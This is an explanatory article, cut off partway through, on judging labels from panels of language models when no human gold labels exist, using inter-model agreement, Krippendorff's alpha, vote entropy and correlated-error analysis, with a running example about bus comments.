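# Using agreement and vote entropy among language models to judge labels without human gold data

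## Labelling text with several language models when no human answers exist

Researchers who study large collections of text usually begin by assigning each text to one of a few predefined categories, then analyse the counts. For decades, research assistants, paid crowd workers and trained experts did this labelling. In the last few years, much of it has moved to large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can follow the same written instructions as a human labeller. The models are fast and cheap, but they make mistakes, and when nobody has labelled the texts by hand, there are no correct answers to check them against. A common response is to ask several models and keep the label that most of them give. Researchers then need to know how far they can use the votes to identify unreliable labels, or whole tasks on which the models are unreliable.

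Suppose a researcher has 1,000 passenger comments about a city's buses, 500 from before a fare rise and 500 from after it, and wants to know whether complaints increased. Five language models from different developers label every comment as positive, negative or neutral without seeing one another's answers, and the label with the most votes wins. The researcher then has 5,000 votes and 1,000 winning labels, but no human answers to compare them with.

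The five models are a *panel*, and the winning label is the *consensus label*. A *gold label* is a human label, often an expert's, that people treat as correct when they evaluate other labels. The bus researcher has no gold labels. The *codebook* is the written set of definitions and rules that every labeller applies, such as what counts as negative. A *shared error* is a wrong label that several models give to the same text. For example, all five models might take "worth every penny" for praise when it has become a standing joke about the fare rise. An *ambiguous item* is a text with more than one defensible label under the codebook, such as "The new buses are quieter but come half as often" when the codebook has no rule for mixed comments.

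### Who does this, and what a wrong label costs

Many social scientists use language models to label text. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers that eight leading journals published between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 that prompt a language model to measure a social concept. These papers contain 50 measurement tasks, 47 of which annotate or code data. The papers most often use the resulting measurements in their main analysis. For eight of the tasks, they reported no validation.

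*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) proposes a protocol for labelling text without human answers, on the grounds that human coding of a very large corpus costs too much and takes too long. A panel of models is one alternative, though some of the studies that use one also had human labels. In *ReviewMap* (2026), a content analysis of peer reviewers' comments, three models from different companies apply a written guideline. Each model labels everything three times. A vote among those three labels gives the model's final label, and a second vote combines the final labels of the three models. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) uses majority votes among models to label harmful social media posts about US elections.

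Dataset builders use the same method to produce training and test data. For *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a Chinese dataset on suicide risk in group chats, 17 models rated 11,189 conversations on a six-class scale. The builders accepted a label only if it received at least two-thirds of the valid votes, and excluded the remaining conversations from training and evaluation. They call the accepted labels "silver", a common term for aggregated labels used in place of gold ones. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) describes three models rereading radiology reports to correct the labels of an existing collection of chest scans.

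A third use is grading the output of other AI systems. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a "jury" of three models because an expert panel could not feasibly score every diagnosis. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) list other tasks in which one model checks another: scoring benchmarks, filtering training text, providing the reward signals that shape a model's behaviour, and monitoring systems already in use.

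A wrong label in a benchmark distorts the comparison between systems, and one in a training set becomes part of what the next model learns. In research, wrong labels can change the conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, describe four kinds of error: a study reports an effect that does not exist, misses one that does, gets its direction wrong, or gets the direction right but exaggerates the size. When they replicated 37 published labelling tasks, labels from the strongest models they tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses.

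Labels can be accurate on average and still bias a comparison. Suppose 150 of the 500 bus comments from before the fare rise are really complaints, and 190 of the 500 from after it. The panel's only errors are on jokes like "worth every penny", which cause it to miss 5 complaints from before the rise and 45 from after it. It therefore counts 145 complaints in each period. The labels are 95% correct, but they show no change when the share of complaints actually rose from 30% to 38%. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) uses the same accuracy figure to make the general point that even a few errors can bias an estimate if they are correlated with a variable under study.

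### Reliability and validity

Labelling is a kind of measurement, and any measurement should be judged separately for reliability and validity. Labels are *reliable* if another labeller, or the same one a week later, would assign the same ones. They are *valid* if they capture what the researcher set out to measure.

Labellers can agree perfectly and still be wrong if the codebook is bad. Suppose the rule is that a comment is negative whenever it contains the word "late". Any five labellers will agree on every comment, but they will miss every complaint about fares and count "never late" as a complaint. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that mechanical rules such as keyword counts are trivial to replicate but usually lose the concept, while rules that leave more to the reader's judgement come closer to the concept and produce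 less agreement. On their account, any codebook that is both usable and valid keeps some ambiguity, but unevenly, with some texts that everyone reads the same way and others that are open to real dispute.

Agreement within a panel is evidence of reliability. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity, since labellers can agree while they all misread the concept or follow an unclear instruction in the same way. De-Marcos and colleagues, whose protocol is based on majority votes, likewise state that agreement across models is "not assumed to imply validity". In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), one model produced the test labels and a second model checked them. The study describes the match as "consistency between two models, not correctness". Inferring correctness from consistency requires an assumption about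 how the models err, and that assumption cannot be derived from the votes alone.

Language models can produce reliable but invalid labels when a prompt doesn't define the concept being labelled. In 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers never defined their concept beyond a word or short phrase. One prompt asked only whether a post was "offensive", which in practice left the model to decide what the word covers. Camuffo and colleagues warn that a model given an underspecified concept may fall back on surface features, such as fluent or promotional language. If five models fall back on the same feature, their labels will be stable but will measure that feature instead of the researcher's concept.

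Reliability still matters. Camuffo and colleagues treat it as a precondition of validity, which seems right for most tasks. If the panel's votes on the bus comments were random, they could not reflect anything in the comments. The claim is less clearly right for contested concepts, where disagreement between people can itself be informative. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) gives hate speech and political affiliation as examples. Language models tend to agree with one another more than human annotators do, so on such tasks their labels may lose the information that human disagreement carries.

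Human labels have the same two properties and can fail on either. Karjus (2026) notes in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* that a human consensus label is usually also an aggregate of judgements made without direct access to the truth. When a model and a human differ, Nakamura and colleagues see three possibilities: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the rules support both labels. Most studies of panels still score them against gold labels, because counting errors requires a reference.

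### The task and the item

The bus researcher first has to decide whether language models can label the comments, or whether the job needs human readers or a better codebook. If the models can do it, the researcher then has to decide which of the 1,000 consensus labels are likely to be wrong, so that somebody can check them.

In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) gave six models ten labelling tasks about computer code and related documents. They propose using agreement between the models to decide whether a task suits language models, and the probability that a model assigns to its own answer to decide which individual samples to hand over to a model.

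A panel's votes provide a signal for each decision, and people probably confuse the two signals because they come from the same votes. *Inter-model agreement* pools the votes over the whole dataset into one number and mostly helps with the decision about the task. *Vote entropy* is calculated for each item. It is zero when all the models give the same label and rises as the votes spread over more labels, so it mostly helps pick out items for review.

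If a panel of five models is unanimous on 900 comments and split on 100, the overall agreement figure will look respectable, but it won't show the researcher which comments to reread. Vote entropy, calculated for each comment, identifies the 100 disputed ones. If all five models share a definition of "negative" that differs from the researcher's, entropy won't reveal the problem, because the models will still agree on most comments. A task with poor overall agreement may still contain several hundred clear-cut comments with good labels, which a researcher would lose by dropping the whole task.

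The division comes more from habit than from mathematics. Averaging vote entropy over all the comments gives a number for the whole task, and de-Marcos and colleagues use a weighted version of entropy this way.

### Why models agree

In the best case, a vote is unanimous because the comment is clear. "The driver was rude and the bus was filthy" is negative on any sensible reading, and five competent models will label it that way.

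Models that agree may also share a mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists several reasons models can agree whether or not they are correct: a common bias, a memorised rule of thumb, or a habit of favouring an answer because of its position in the list of options. Karjus adds shared training data and shared cultural bias. Choosing models from different companies does not rule this out, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents matching wrong answers between models with no publicly stated connection. Majority voting cancels occasional, independent errors but can amplify a shared bias, as Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021) explain for human crowds in *In Search of Ambiguity*. If five models all miss the joke in "worth every penny", they produce a unanimous label with zero entropy, just as they do for the filthy bus.

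Models may also share a default label because the researcher gave them one. Codebooks often include an instruction for doubtful cases. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had four chatbots label Bengali social media comments, with instructions to choose "Other" if the topic was unclear, "Neutral" if the sentiment was unclear, and "No" if the model could not tell whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. Models that follow such rules will agree on every comment that none of them can classify, and in the data this shared uncertainty will look like shared confidence.

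Some agreement is also due to chance, especially when one label dominates. If five models picked among three equally likely labels at random, without reading the comments, they would be unanimous on about 12 comments in 1,000. If each instead picked "neutral" at random 80% of the time, they would be unanimous on about 328. Some measures of agreement therefore correct for chance.

### Why they disagree

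Some comments divide the panel because they are ambiguous. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) gives an example in which labellers judge whether a sentence saying that success requires productivity follows from one saying that a year was both productive and successful. The answer depends on how plausible the reader finds the link between the two sentences, and careful readers can differ. Pradhan and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases, which would leave even an expert unsure what to do, from difficult ones, which an expert can settle.

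An unclear codebook produces similar splits, but these are easier to fix. When asked whether a picture shows a dog, one labeller counts a wolf and another does not, and looking more closely at the picture will not settle the disagreement. Only the person who set the task can decide whether wolves count, and adding that rule to the instructions settles later cases too. The mixed comment about quieter, rarer buses is also ambiguous under the present codebook, but would not be if the researcher added a rule that any complaint makes a comment negative. The border between an ambiguous text and an unclear rule is therefore not sharp, though Nakamura and colleagues expect some ambiguity to remain however much the codebook is redrafted.

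Disagreement may instead come from a weakness in one of the models. A small or old model may miss a negation or misread slang, and so vote against four better models on comments that are clear. Even a good model can change its answer on a borderline comment when the prompt is reworded slightly.

A three-to-two split may call for keeping both labels, rewriting a rule or replacing a model, and the split alone doesn't show which. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of human annotation in which managers treated low agreement as careless work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from problems with the instructions or the data. A researcher using a panel of models could repeat the mistake by dropping whichever model dissents most often and leaving the codebook unchanged.

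## How agreement and vote entropy are calculated

Agreement and entropy measures use the same table of votes. For the bus comments, the table has 1,000 rows, one for each comment, and five columns, one for each model. Agreement measures compare pairs of votes across the whole table, while entropy is calculated one row at a time.

### Agreement between pairs of models

Raw pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of votes on the same item that match. Five votes form ten pairs. If four models call a comment negative and one calls it neutral, the six pairs among the four match and the other four pairs do not, so agreement on that comment is 0.6. A three-to-two split has four matching pairs and scores 0.4. For a panel of *m* models, the general formula for one item is

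Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / *m*(*m* − 1)

where *n* is the number of votes for a label and the sum runs over the labels. The figure for the dataset is the mean over all items. Suppose the bus panel is unanimous on 900 comments, splits four to one on 60 and splits three to two on 40. Its raw agreement is (900 + 36 + 16) / 1,000, or 0.952.

This number is hard to compare between tasks because chance agreement varies. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that two people who label at random agree on half the items when there are two equally likely labels, but on only a third when there are three. If 95% of the items share one label, two people who assign that label at random 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

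Chance-corrected coefficients rescale the raw figure:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

*Cohen's kappa* compares two labellers and calculates expected agreement from each one's own label frequencies. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would both say "statement" 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4) and both say "request" 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6), so the expected agreement is 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. For a larger panel, researchers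 either average kappa over all pairs of models or use a generalised version.

*Krippendorff's alpha* pools the votes of all the labellers and works with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

When the labels have no order, observed disagreement is one minus raw pairwise agreement. Expected disagreement is the probability that two votes drawn at random from the whole table, regardless of item, differ. The 100 utterances have 200 labels, 70 of them "statement" and 130 "request", so two random draws differ with probability 2 × 70 × 130 / (200 × 199), or 0.457. With an observed disagreement of 0.30, alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.457, or 0.34. If 30% of the bus panel's votes are negative, 50% neutral and 20% positive, the expected disagreement is 1 − (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04), or 0.62. With an observed disagreement of 0.048, alpha is 1 − 0.048 / 0.62, about 0.92.

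Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend alpha partly because it works with any number of labellers and with missing labels. Both properties suit a panel of models, since models sometimes refuse an item or return an unusable answer. Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others. In the paper's worked example, five people rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally and 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the scale into account, because most disagreements were only one step apart. The labels negative, neutral and positive also have an order, so the bus researcher needs to state which version of alpha the study uses.

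Kappa and alpha differ when labellers use the labels at different rates. In *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation*, Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023) had four language models guess the gender of people who wrote German reviews. Kappa was 0.27 and alpha was −0.01, probably because some models leaned towards "male" and others towards "female". Kappa includes such leanings in its chance baseline, so they lower the score less. For judging reliability, Artstein and Poesio prefer alpha and its close relatives, since a systematic leaning makes labels harder to reproduce. They also see a use for kappa, since advice to buy a stock deserves more trust when it comes from an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst than when it comes from two analysts who always think alike.

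### Rare labels

Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it can be low when one label is rare, even if raw agreement is high. Suppose two models check 100 of the bus comments for reports of an accident. Both flag the same 2 comments, both clear the same 93, and they disagree on 5. One model flags 4 comments in total and the other flags 5. Raw agreement is 95%. Expected agreement is 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.96 × 0.95, or 0.914, so kappa is 0.036 / 0.086, or about 0.42. If half the comments had reported accidents, the same 5 disagreements would have given a kappa of about 0.90.

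Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa, even though the two models agree on 95 comments out of 100. A labeller who cleared every comment without reading it would also be right most of the time, so only the rare label tests whether the models can tell the two kinds of comment apart. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa roughly equals the share of one labeller's rare labels that the other labeller also gives. Here that share is 2 out of 4 or 2 out of 5, depending on which model's flags are counted. Agreement of 95% may be enough for somebody who only needs most of the labels to be right, but not for somebody who wants to count accidents, because both models flagged only two of the seven comments that either flagged.

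In a small sample, a single label can also change kappa substantially. If the first model flagged one more of the comments that the second had flagged, kappa would rise from 0.42 to 0.58. If a panel gives every item the same label, alpha is undefined because the expected disagreement is zero.

The effect appears in labels that Nakamura and two colleagues produced by coding 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.37. They agreed 88% of the time on whether a text concerned fiscal policy, but alpha was 0.73. In all four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85% and alpha was below 0.45.

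Raw agreement can mislead in the opposite direction, by making chance agreement look meaningful. In the study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, models guessing the age group of French reviewers had a raw agreement of 0.68 but an alpha of 0.01. This could happen if about four in five votes went to the same age group, since chance alone would then produce nearly all of the agreement. Readers therefore need raw agreement, alpha and the frequency of each label to interpret a panel's votes.

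### Where the cut-offs for alpha come from

Researchers usually treat an alpha of at least 0.8 as reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions. Both cut-offs come from a 1980 textbook by Klaus Krippendorff, the communication scholar who devised alpha. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 cut-off to a remark that, in content analysis, correlations between two coded variables tended to be insignificant when the hand-coded data had a reliability below 0.8. Krippendorff heavily hedged the 0.667 cut-off, according to Artstein and Poesio, and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". In a 2004 passage quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate*, 0.667 is "the lowest conceivable limit". Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale, on which anything above 0.6 is "substantial"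 agreement.

All of these are rules of thumb for agreement among people. Hayes and Krippendorff assume trained observers who work independently and are common enough that another team could find similar ones. High agreement then suggests that the other team would produce much the same data. Five language models trained on overlapping text are a poor sample of possible readers, so an alpha of 0.8 among them is weaker evidence that other readers would agree. De-Marcos and colleagues nevertheless treat 0.8 as a sign of strong reliability among models, and require only 0.6 before they turn the votes into consensus labels. When their eleven models sort scientific citations by purpose, alpha is 0.68 if the prompt describes each category, which meets the 0.6 threshold, but 0.57 if the prompt only names the categories.

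The original argument for 0.8 also assumed that labellers disagree at random. Reidsma and Carletta simulated labellers who overused one of five labels, trained a classifier on their labels, and tested it against labels with the same flaw. The classifier often looked more accurate than it was, because it had learned to overuse the same label. When the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8. Models that all overuse a label on the same items would cause the same problem without lowering agreement.

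### Vote entropy and Gini impurity

For a single item, vote entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the votes that a label receives and the sum runs over the labels with at least one vote. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives the same formula as a tool for active learning, the practice of choosing which examples people should label next when they train a model.

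If a panel of eleven models splits nine to two, the vote shares are 0.818 and 0.182. They contribute 0.237 and 0.447 bits, so the entropy is 0.68 bits. A six-to-five split gives 0.99 bits, almost the maximum of 1 for two labels. Software that uses natural logarithms would report the six-to-five split as 0.69, so two programs may give different entropies for the same votes only because they use different units.

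*Gini impurity*, 1 − Σ *p*², is a simpler alternative. For two labels it equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), which runs from 0 to 0.5. Nakamura and colleagues apply this two-label form to the votes of 13 models. Multiplying an item's Gini impurity by *m* / (*m* − 1) gives the share of pairs that disagree, and the average of that share over a dataset is the observed disagreement in alpha.

| Split of eleven votes | Pairwise agreement | Vote entropy (bits) | Gini impurity |
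|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–1 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 9–2 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 8–3 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 9–1–1 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| 6–5 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 7–2–2 | 0.42 | 1.31 | 0.53 |
| 5–3–3 | 0.29 | 1.54 | 0.64 |

Entropy and Gini impurity always rank items in the same order when there are two labels, but sometimes differ when there are three or more, because entropy gives more weight to single votes. For example, a 9–1–1 split is slightly more disputed than an 8–3 split by entropy, but clearly less disputed by Gini impurity.

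Neither measure tracks how close the vote was. Both score a 7–2–2 vote as more divided than a 6–5 vote, although the winning label leads by five votes in the first and by one in the second. The margin between the top two labels shows which consensus labels a single changed vote could overturn. The software that de-Marcos and colleagues use can also report this margin. Entropy and Gini impurity also ignore any order among the labels. A 6–5 split between negative and positive scores the same as one between negative and neutral, though most people would find the first more worrying.

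Vote entropy is very coarse when the panel is small. Three models can agree, split two to one, or all differ, which gives entropies of 0, 0.92 and 1.58 bits, and only the first two are possible on a task with two labels. If three models split two to one on 150 bus comments and the researcher has time to reread 60, entropy can't be used to choose which 60, because it is the same for all 150. On a three-label task, five models can split in five different ways and eleven models in sixteen, counting only how many votes each side gets and not which label gets them.

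Larger panels are also unanimous less often, even if the models are no worse. Suppose each model independently calls a comment neutral with probability 0.9 and negative otherwise. Expected pairwise agreement is 0.82 for a panel of any size, but a panel of three will be unanimous on about 73% of comments and a panel of eleven on about 31%. The share of items with zero entropy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of models.

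### Comparing tasks with different numbers of labels

The highest possible entropy rises with the number of available labels, from 1 bit for two labels to 1.585 for three and 3.81 for fourteen. On a three-label task, the 5–3–3 split has an entropy of 1.54 bits, close to the 1.57 bits of 4–4–3, the most even split of eleven votes. On a fourteen-label task, 1.54 bits would be less than half the 3.81-bit maximum.

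Dividing entropy by its maximum possible value can reverse a comparison between tasks. De-Marcos and colleagues use a version of entropy that gives more weight to models that usually match the consensus. They report a mean of 0.205 for sorting film reviews into two classes and 0.442 for sorting encyclopedia entries into fourteen. The maximum is about three and a half times as high for the second task, because eleven votes can spread over eleven of the fourteen labels. As a share of the maximum, entropy is lower for the encyclopedia entries, so the models disagreed less on them. Alpha is also higher for that task, at 0.93 against 0.91, which indicates more agreement.

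Researchers deal with this by dividing entropy by its maximum, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. Some divide by the logarithm of the number of labels and others by the logarithm of the number of models. The correct divisor is the logarithm of the smaller number, since votes can't spread over more labels than exist or over more labels than there are voters. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011) use this divisor in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, which first appeared in 1999.

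*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides vote entropy by the logarithm of the number of models. This suits the study, in which six models chose among 30 labels, because dividing by the logarithm of 30 would give a score of only 0.53 when all six models chose different labels. But with eleven models and two labels, the formula gives a 6–5 split a score of 0.29, which looks like mild disagreement even though the panel is as divided as it can be.

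Normalising entropy does not make tasks fully comparable. If only two of fourteen labels are plausible for an item and eleven models split 6–5 between them, the normalised entropy is only 0.29, because the scale allows for nine other labels, all implausible for that item. Normalising does not affect how items rank within one task, since every entropy is divided by the same number.

### Entropy for each label

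Averaging entropy by label shows which parts of a codebook cause trouble. In the study by He and colleagues, which used the results to decide where experts should help revise a codebook for tutoring transcripts, a label's score is the mean entropy of the items on which at least one model used it, weighted by how many models did:

score of a label = Σ (votes for the label on an item × entropy of the item) / Σ (votes for the label on an item)

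They use normalised entropy, but the calculation works the same way in bits. Suppose five models label three bus comments. All five label the first one negative, so its entropy is 0. The second gets three votes for negative and two for neutral, which gives 0.97 bits. The third gets four for neutral and one for positive, which gives 0.72. The score for "negative" is (5 × 0 + 3 × 0.97) / 8, or 0.36. For "neutral" it is (2 × 0.97 + 4 × 0.72) / 6, or 0.80, and for "positive" it is 0.72. The models tend to use "neutral" on comments they disagree on, which suggests that the codebook's definition of "neutral" needs attention first.

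He and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't mean the label is wrong where models use it. The score for "positive" in this example is based on a single vote, and one weak model that applies a label haphazardly to clear comments could raise that label's score, so it's worth reporting the number of votes behind each score.

### Different models, repeated runs and reworded prompts

The votes can come from different models, from one model asked the same question several times, or from one model asked once with each of several versions of the prompt. The formulas are the same in all three cases, but the results mean different things.

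In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement, Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability in human coding. *Stability* is whether one coder gives the same labels again, *replicability* is whether different coders working independently from the same instructions give the same labels, and *accuracy* is whether the labels match a trusted standard. Replicability is stronger evidence than stability and weaker evidence than accuracy. Repeated runs of one model test only stability, so a model that misreads "worth every penny" the same way each time will produce a unanimous vote. The amount of variation also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. At a temperature of zero, repeated runs give nearly identical answers, so their entropy is almost uninformative.

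Votes from different models come closest to a test of replicability, as long as no model receives another's answers. Krippendorff warns that agreement is deceptively high when coders discuss the instructions or settle doubts by consensus. Choosing coders who know one another well has the same effect, and using several versions of one company's model may too.

Rewording the prompt falls outside this scheme because it changes the instructions, which replicability holds fixed. It shows how much a label depends on wording, which can still be useful because, for most of the models Nakamura and colleagues tested, small prompt changes altered the labels more on texts that had also divided human coders. They found that repeated runs of a single model can also signal ambiguity, though not equally well in every case. Giving a model different roles may add less variety. In a preliminary test by He and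 colleagues, agreement depended more on which model gave the label than on which expert persona the prompt assigned, and the team then used six models from six developers.

Some studies combine votes from different models with votes from repeated runs of the same model. *ReviewMap* runs each of its three models three times and takes a vote within each model first. Pooling all nine votes would be riskier. If each model gives the same answer every time, a 6–3 split among nine votes is equivalent to a 2–1 split among three models. The entropy is 0.92 bits either way, but nine votes look like more evidence than three models can provide.

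### Entropy of a model's own probabilities

Vote entropy uses only the label each model chooses. Many models can also assign a probability to each label before choosing one. Applying the same formula to those probabilities gives a quantity with a similar name, which is easy to confuse with vote entropy but measures how unsure a single model is. If five models each put 55% on "negative" and 45% on "neutral", they are all very unsure, but they all vote "negative", so the vote entropy is zero.

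Argamon-Engelson and Dagan illustrate the difference with coins of several colours, where each colour has its own unknown chance of landing heads. Four models estimate those chances and predict the more likely side. For red coins, the estimates are 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. Every model predicts heads, so the vote entropy is 0, while the average entropy of the models' own probabilities is 0.98 bits. For blue coins, two models estimate 0.45 and two estimate 0.55. Each model is about as unsure as before, but the votes split two to two, so the vote entropy is 1. For green coins, one model estimates 0.48 and the others 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The vote entropy is 0.81, higher than for red, although the models are on average more certain of their predictions.

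They preferred vote entropy because they wanted to find the examples a model would learn most from. All four models already make the best possible prediction for red coins, and more flips would not change it. Someone checking labels wants to know whether the labels are correct. A model that has learned that a coin lands heads 55% of the time will always predict heads and will be wrong on 45% of the flips. A panel of such models would agree on every flip, giving a vote entropy of zero, and would all make the same mistakes.

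## When agreement between models implies that a label is correct

A majority vote is more reliable than the individual voters if each voter is usually right and their mistakes are unrelated. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785. In the modern version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. The probability that the majority is right then rises as voters join (considering only odd numbers of voters, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

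### Independent errors

Suppose the bus researcher asks five models whether a comment is a complaint, yes or no. Half of the comments are complaints, and each model correctly labels 80% of the complaints and 80% of the other comments. A model is four times as likely to vote "complaint" when the comment is a complaint as when it is not. If the models' errors are independent, these factors multiply, so five votes for "complaint" give odds of 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, that the label is correct. In a 3–2 vote, the two dissenting votes cancel two of the others and leave odds of 4 to 1, the same as a single model's vote.

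Under these assumptions, the odds depend only on the margin. Eleven such models that split 8–3 have the same five-vote margin as a unanimous panel of five, so the odds are again 1,024 to 1. The vote entropy, however, is 0.85 bits instead of zero.

The odds also depend on how common the label is. If only 5% of the comments report an accident, the odds of an accident are 1 to 19 before any model votes. A unanimous vote for "accident" raises them to about 54 to 1. A 3–2 vote for "accident" raises them to only 4 to 19, so the majority label is right 17% of the time.

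On the balanced task, a majority vote of five models is right on 94% of comments, and a majority vote of fifteen is right on 99.6%. Adding models can produce near-perfect labels only if the models' errors are independent.

### Comments that mislead every model

Researchers usually keep the models from seeing one another's answers, which stops them from influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not guarantee independent votes. Voters who never communicate can still share causes, such as the same evidence or concepts, that usually make them right or wrong together. The five models, for example, read the same comment under the same codebook and learned from overlapping text.

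*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that when all jurors judge from the same evidence, the majority's accuracy converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading as jurors are added, rather than to 1 as in Condorcet's result. For a panel of models, the evidence is the text of the comment.

Suppose that 5% of the comments mislead every model, as "worth every penny" might, and that the models are 80% accurate and independent on the rest. Out of 1,000 comments, the panel of five will agree unanimously on the right label for about 311 and on the wrong label for about 50. The *unanimous error rate*, which is the share of unanimously labelled items whose label is wrong, is about 14%, compared with 0.1% without the misleading comments.

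With fifteen such models, about 60% of the unanimous labels are wrong. The models still all give the wrong label to the 50 misleading comments, but because they err independently on ordinary comments, they are seldom unanimous there, and only about 33 unanimous labels are correct. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the majority labels rises from 89% to 95% with the larger panel, which is nearly Dietrich and List's limit. A researcher who used fifteen models, trusted the unanimous labels and reread everything else would therefore accept more wrong labels than correct ones without checking them.

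Real panels do better than this because many items are easy. If half of the comments are so clear that every model gets them right, and 5% mislead every model, the unanimous error rate is about 7% with five models and 9% with fifteen. It can't rise much further, because a very large panel is unanimous only on the clear and misleading comments, and 5 of every 55 of those are misleading. The reliability of a unanimous label in a large panel therefore depends on the ratio of clear items to misleading ones. That ratio can't be estimated from the votes, because both kinds of item have zero entropy.

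Condorcet's theorem may not justify trusting the majority even when sarcastic comments are considered separately. The models' errors on these comments may well be independent, but each model may also be wrong more often than right, in which case adding models makes the majority less accurate. If each of five models reads 30% of the sarcastic comments correctly and their errors are independent, their majority reads only 16% correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension: independence becomes plausible only after fixing all the common causes, and under some of those causes the voters do worse than a coin toss.

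### How often two models make the same mistake

Real errors are rarely either independent or identical. The usual measure of the overlap is the correlation between errors, ρ. To calculate it, score each model 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and they are both wrong on a share *B* of the items, the covariance of the two scores is *B* − *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Solving for *B* gives

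*B* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess due to correlation. *B* can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, since two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. Gorbett and colleagues use this formula for the rate at which two models accept the same false claim. On a task with two labels, two models that are both wrong must have chosen the same label. With more labels, they may have chosen different wrong ones, so *B* is an upper limit on how often they agree on a wrong label.

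Take one model that is wrong on 10% of the comments and another that is wrong on 5%, still with two labels:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Agreement | Agreed labels that are wrong | Better model's errors on which the other disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 86% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 91% | 3.4% | 38% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 95% | 5.3% | 0% |

Each model's accuracy is the same in all three rows. As the models' errors overlap more, they agree more often, and more of the labels they agree on are wrong. Someone who sees only the votes would probably prefer the last pair, which agrees 95% of the time, even though none of the better model's errors show up as disagreements.

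The formula also shows that choosing models with a low error correlation isn't enough. Suppose the researcher replaces the 5% model with one that is wrong on 20% of comments, and the error correlation with the first model drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The two models are now wrong together on 4.4% of comments instead of 3.1%. Gorbett and colleagues similarly point out that a more diverse checker, picked from a different model family, may make more mistakes.

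### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

If errors are independent, agreement can do more than support individual labels. With three models, it is enough to work out how accurate each one is without a single gold label. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that on a two-label task, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong:

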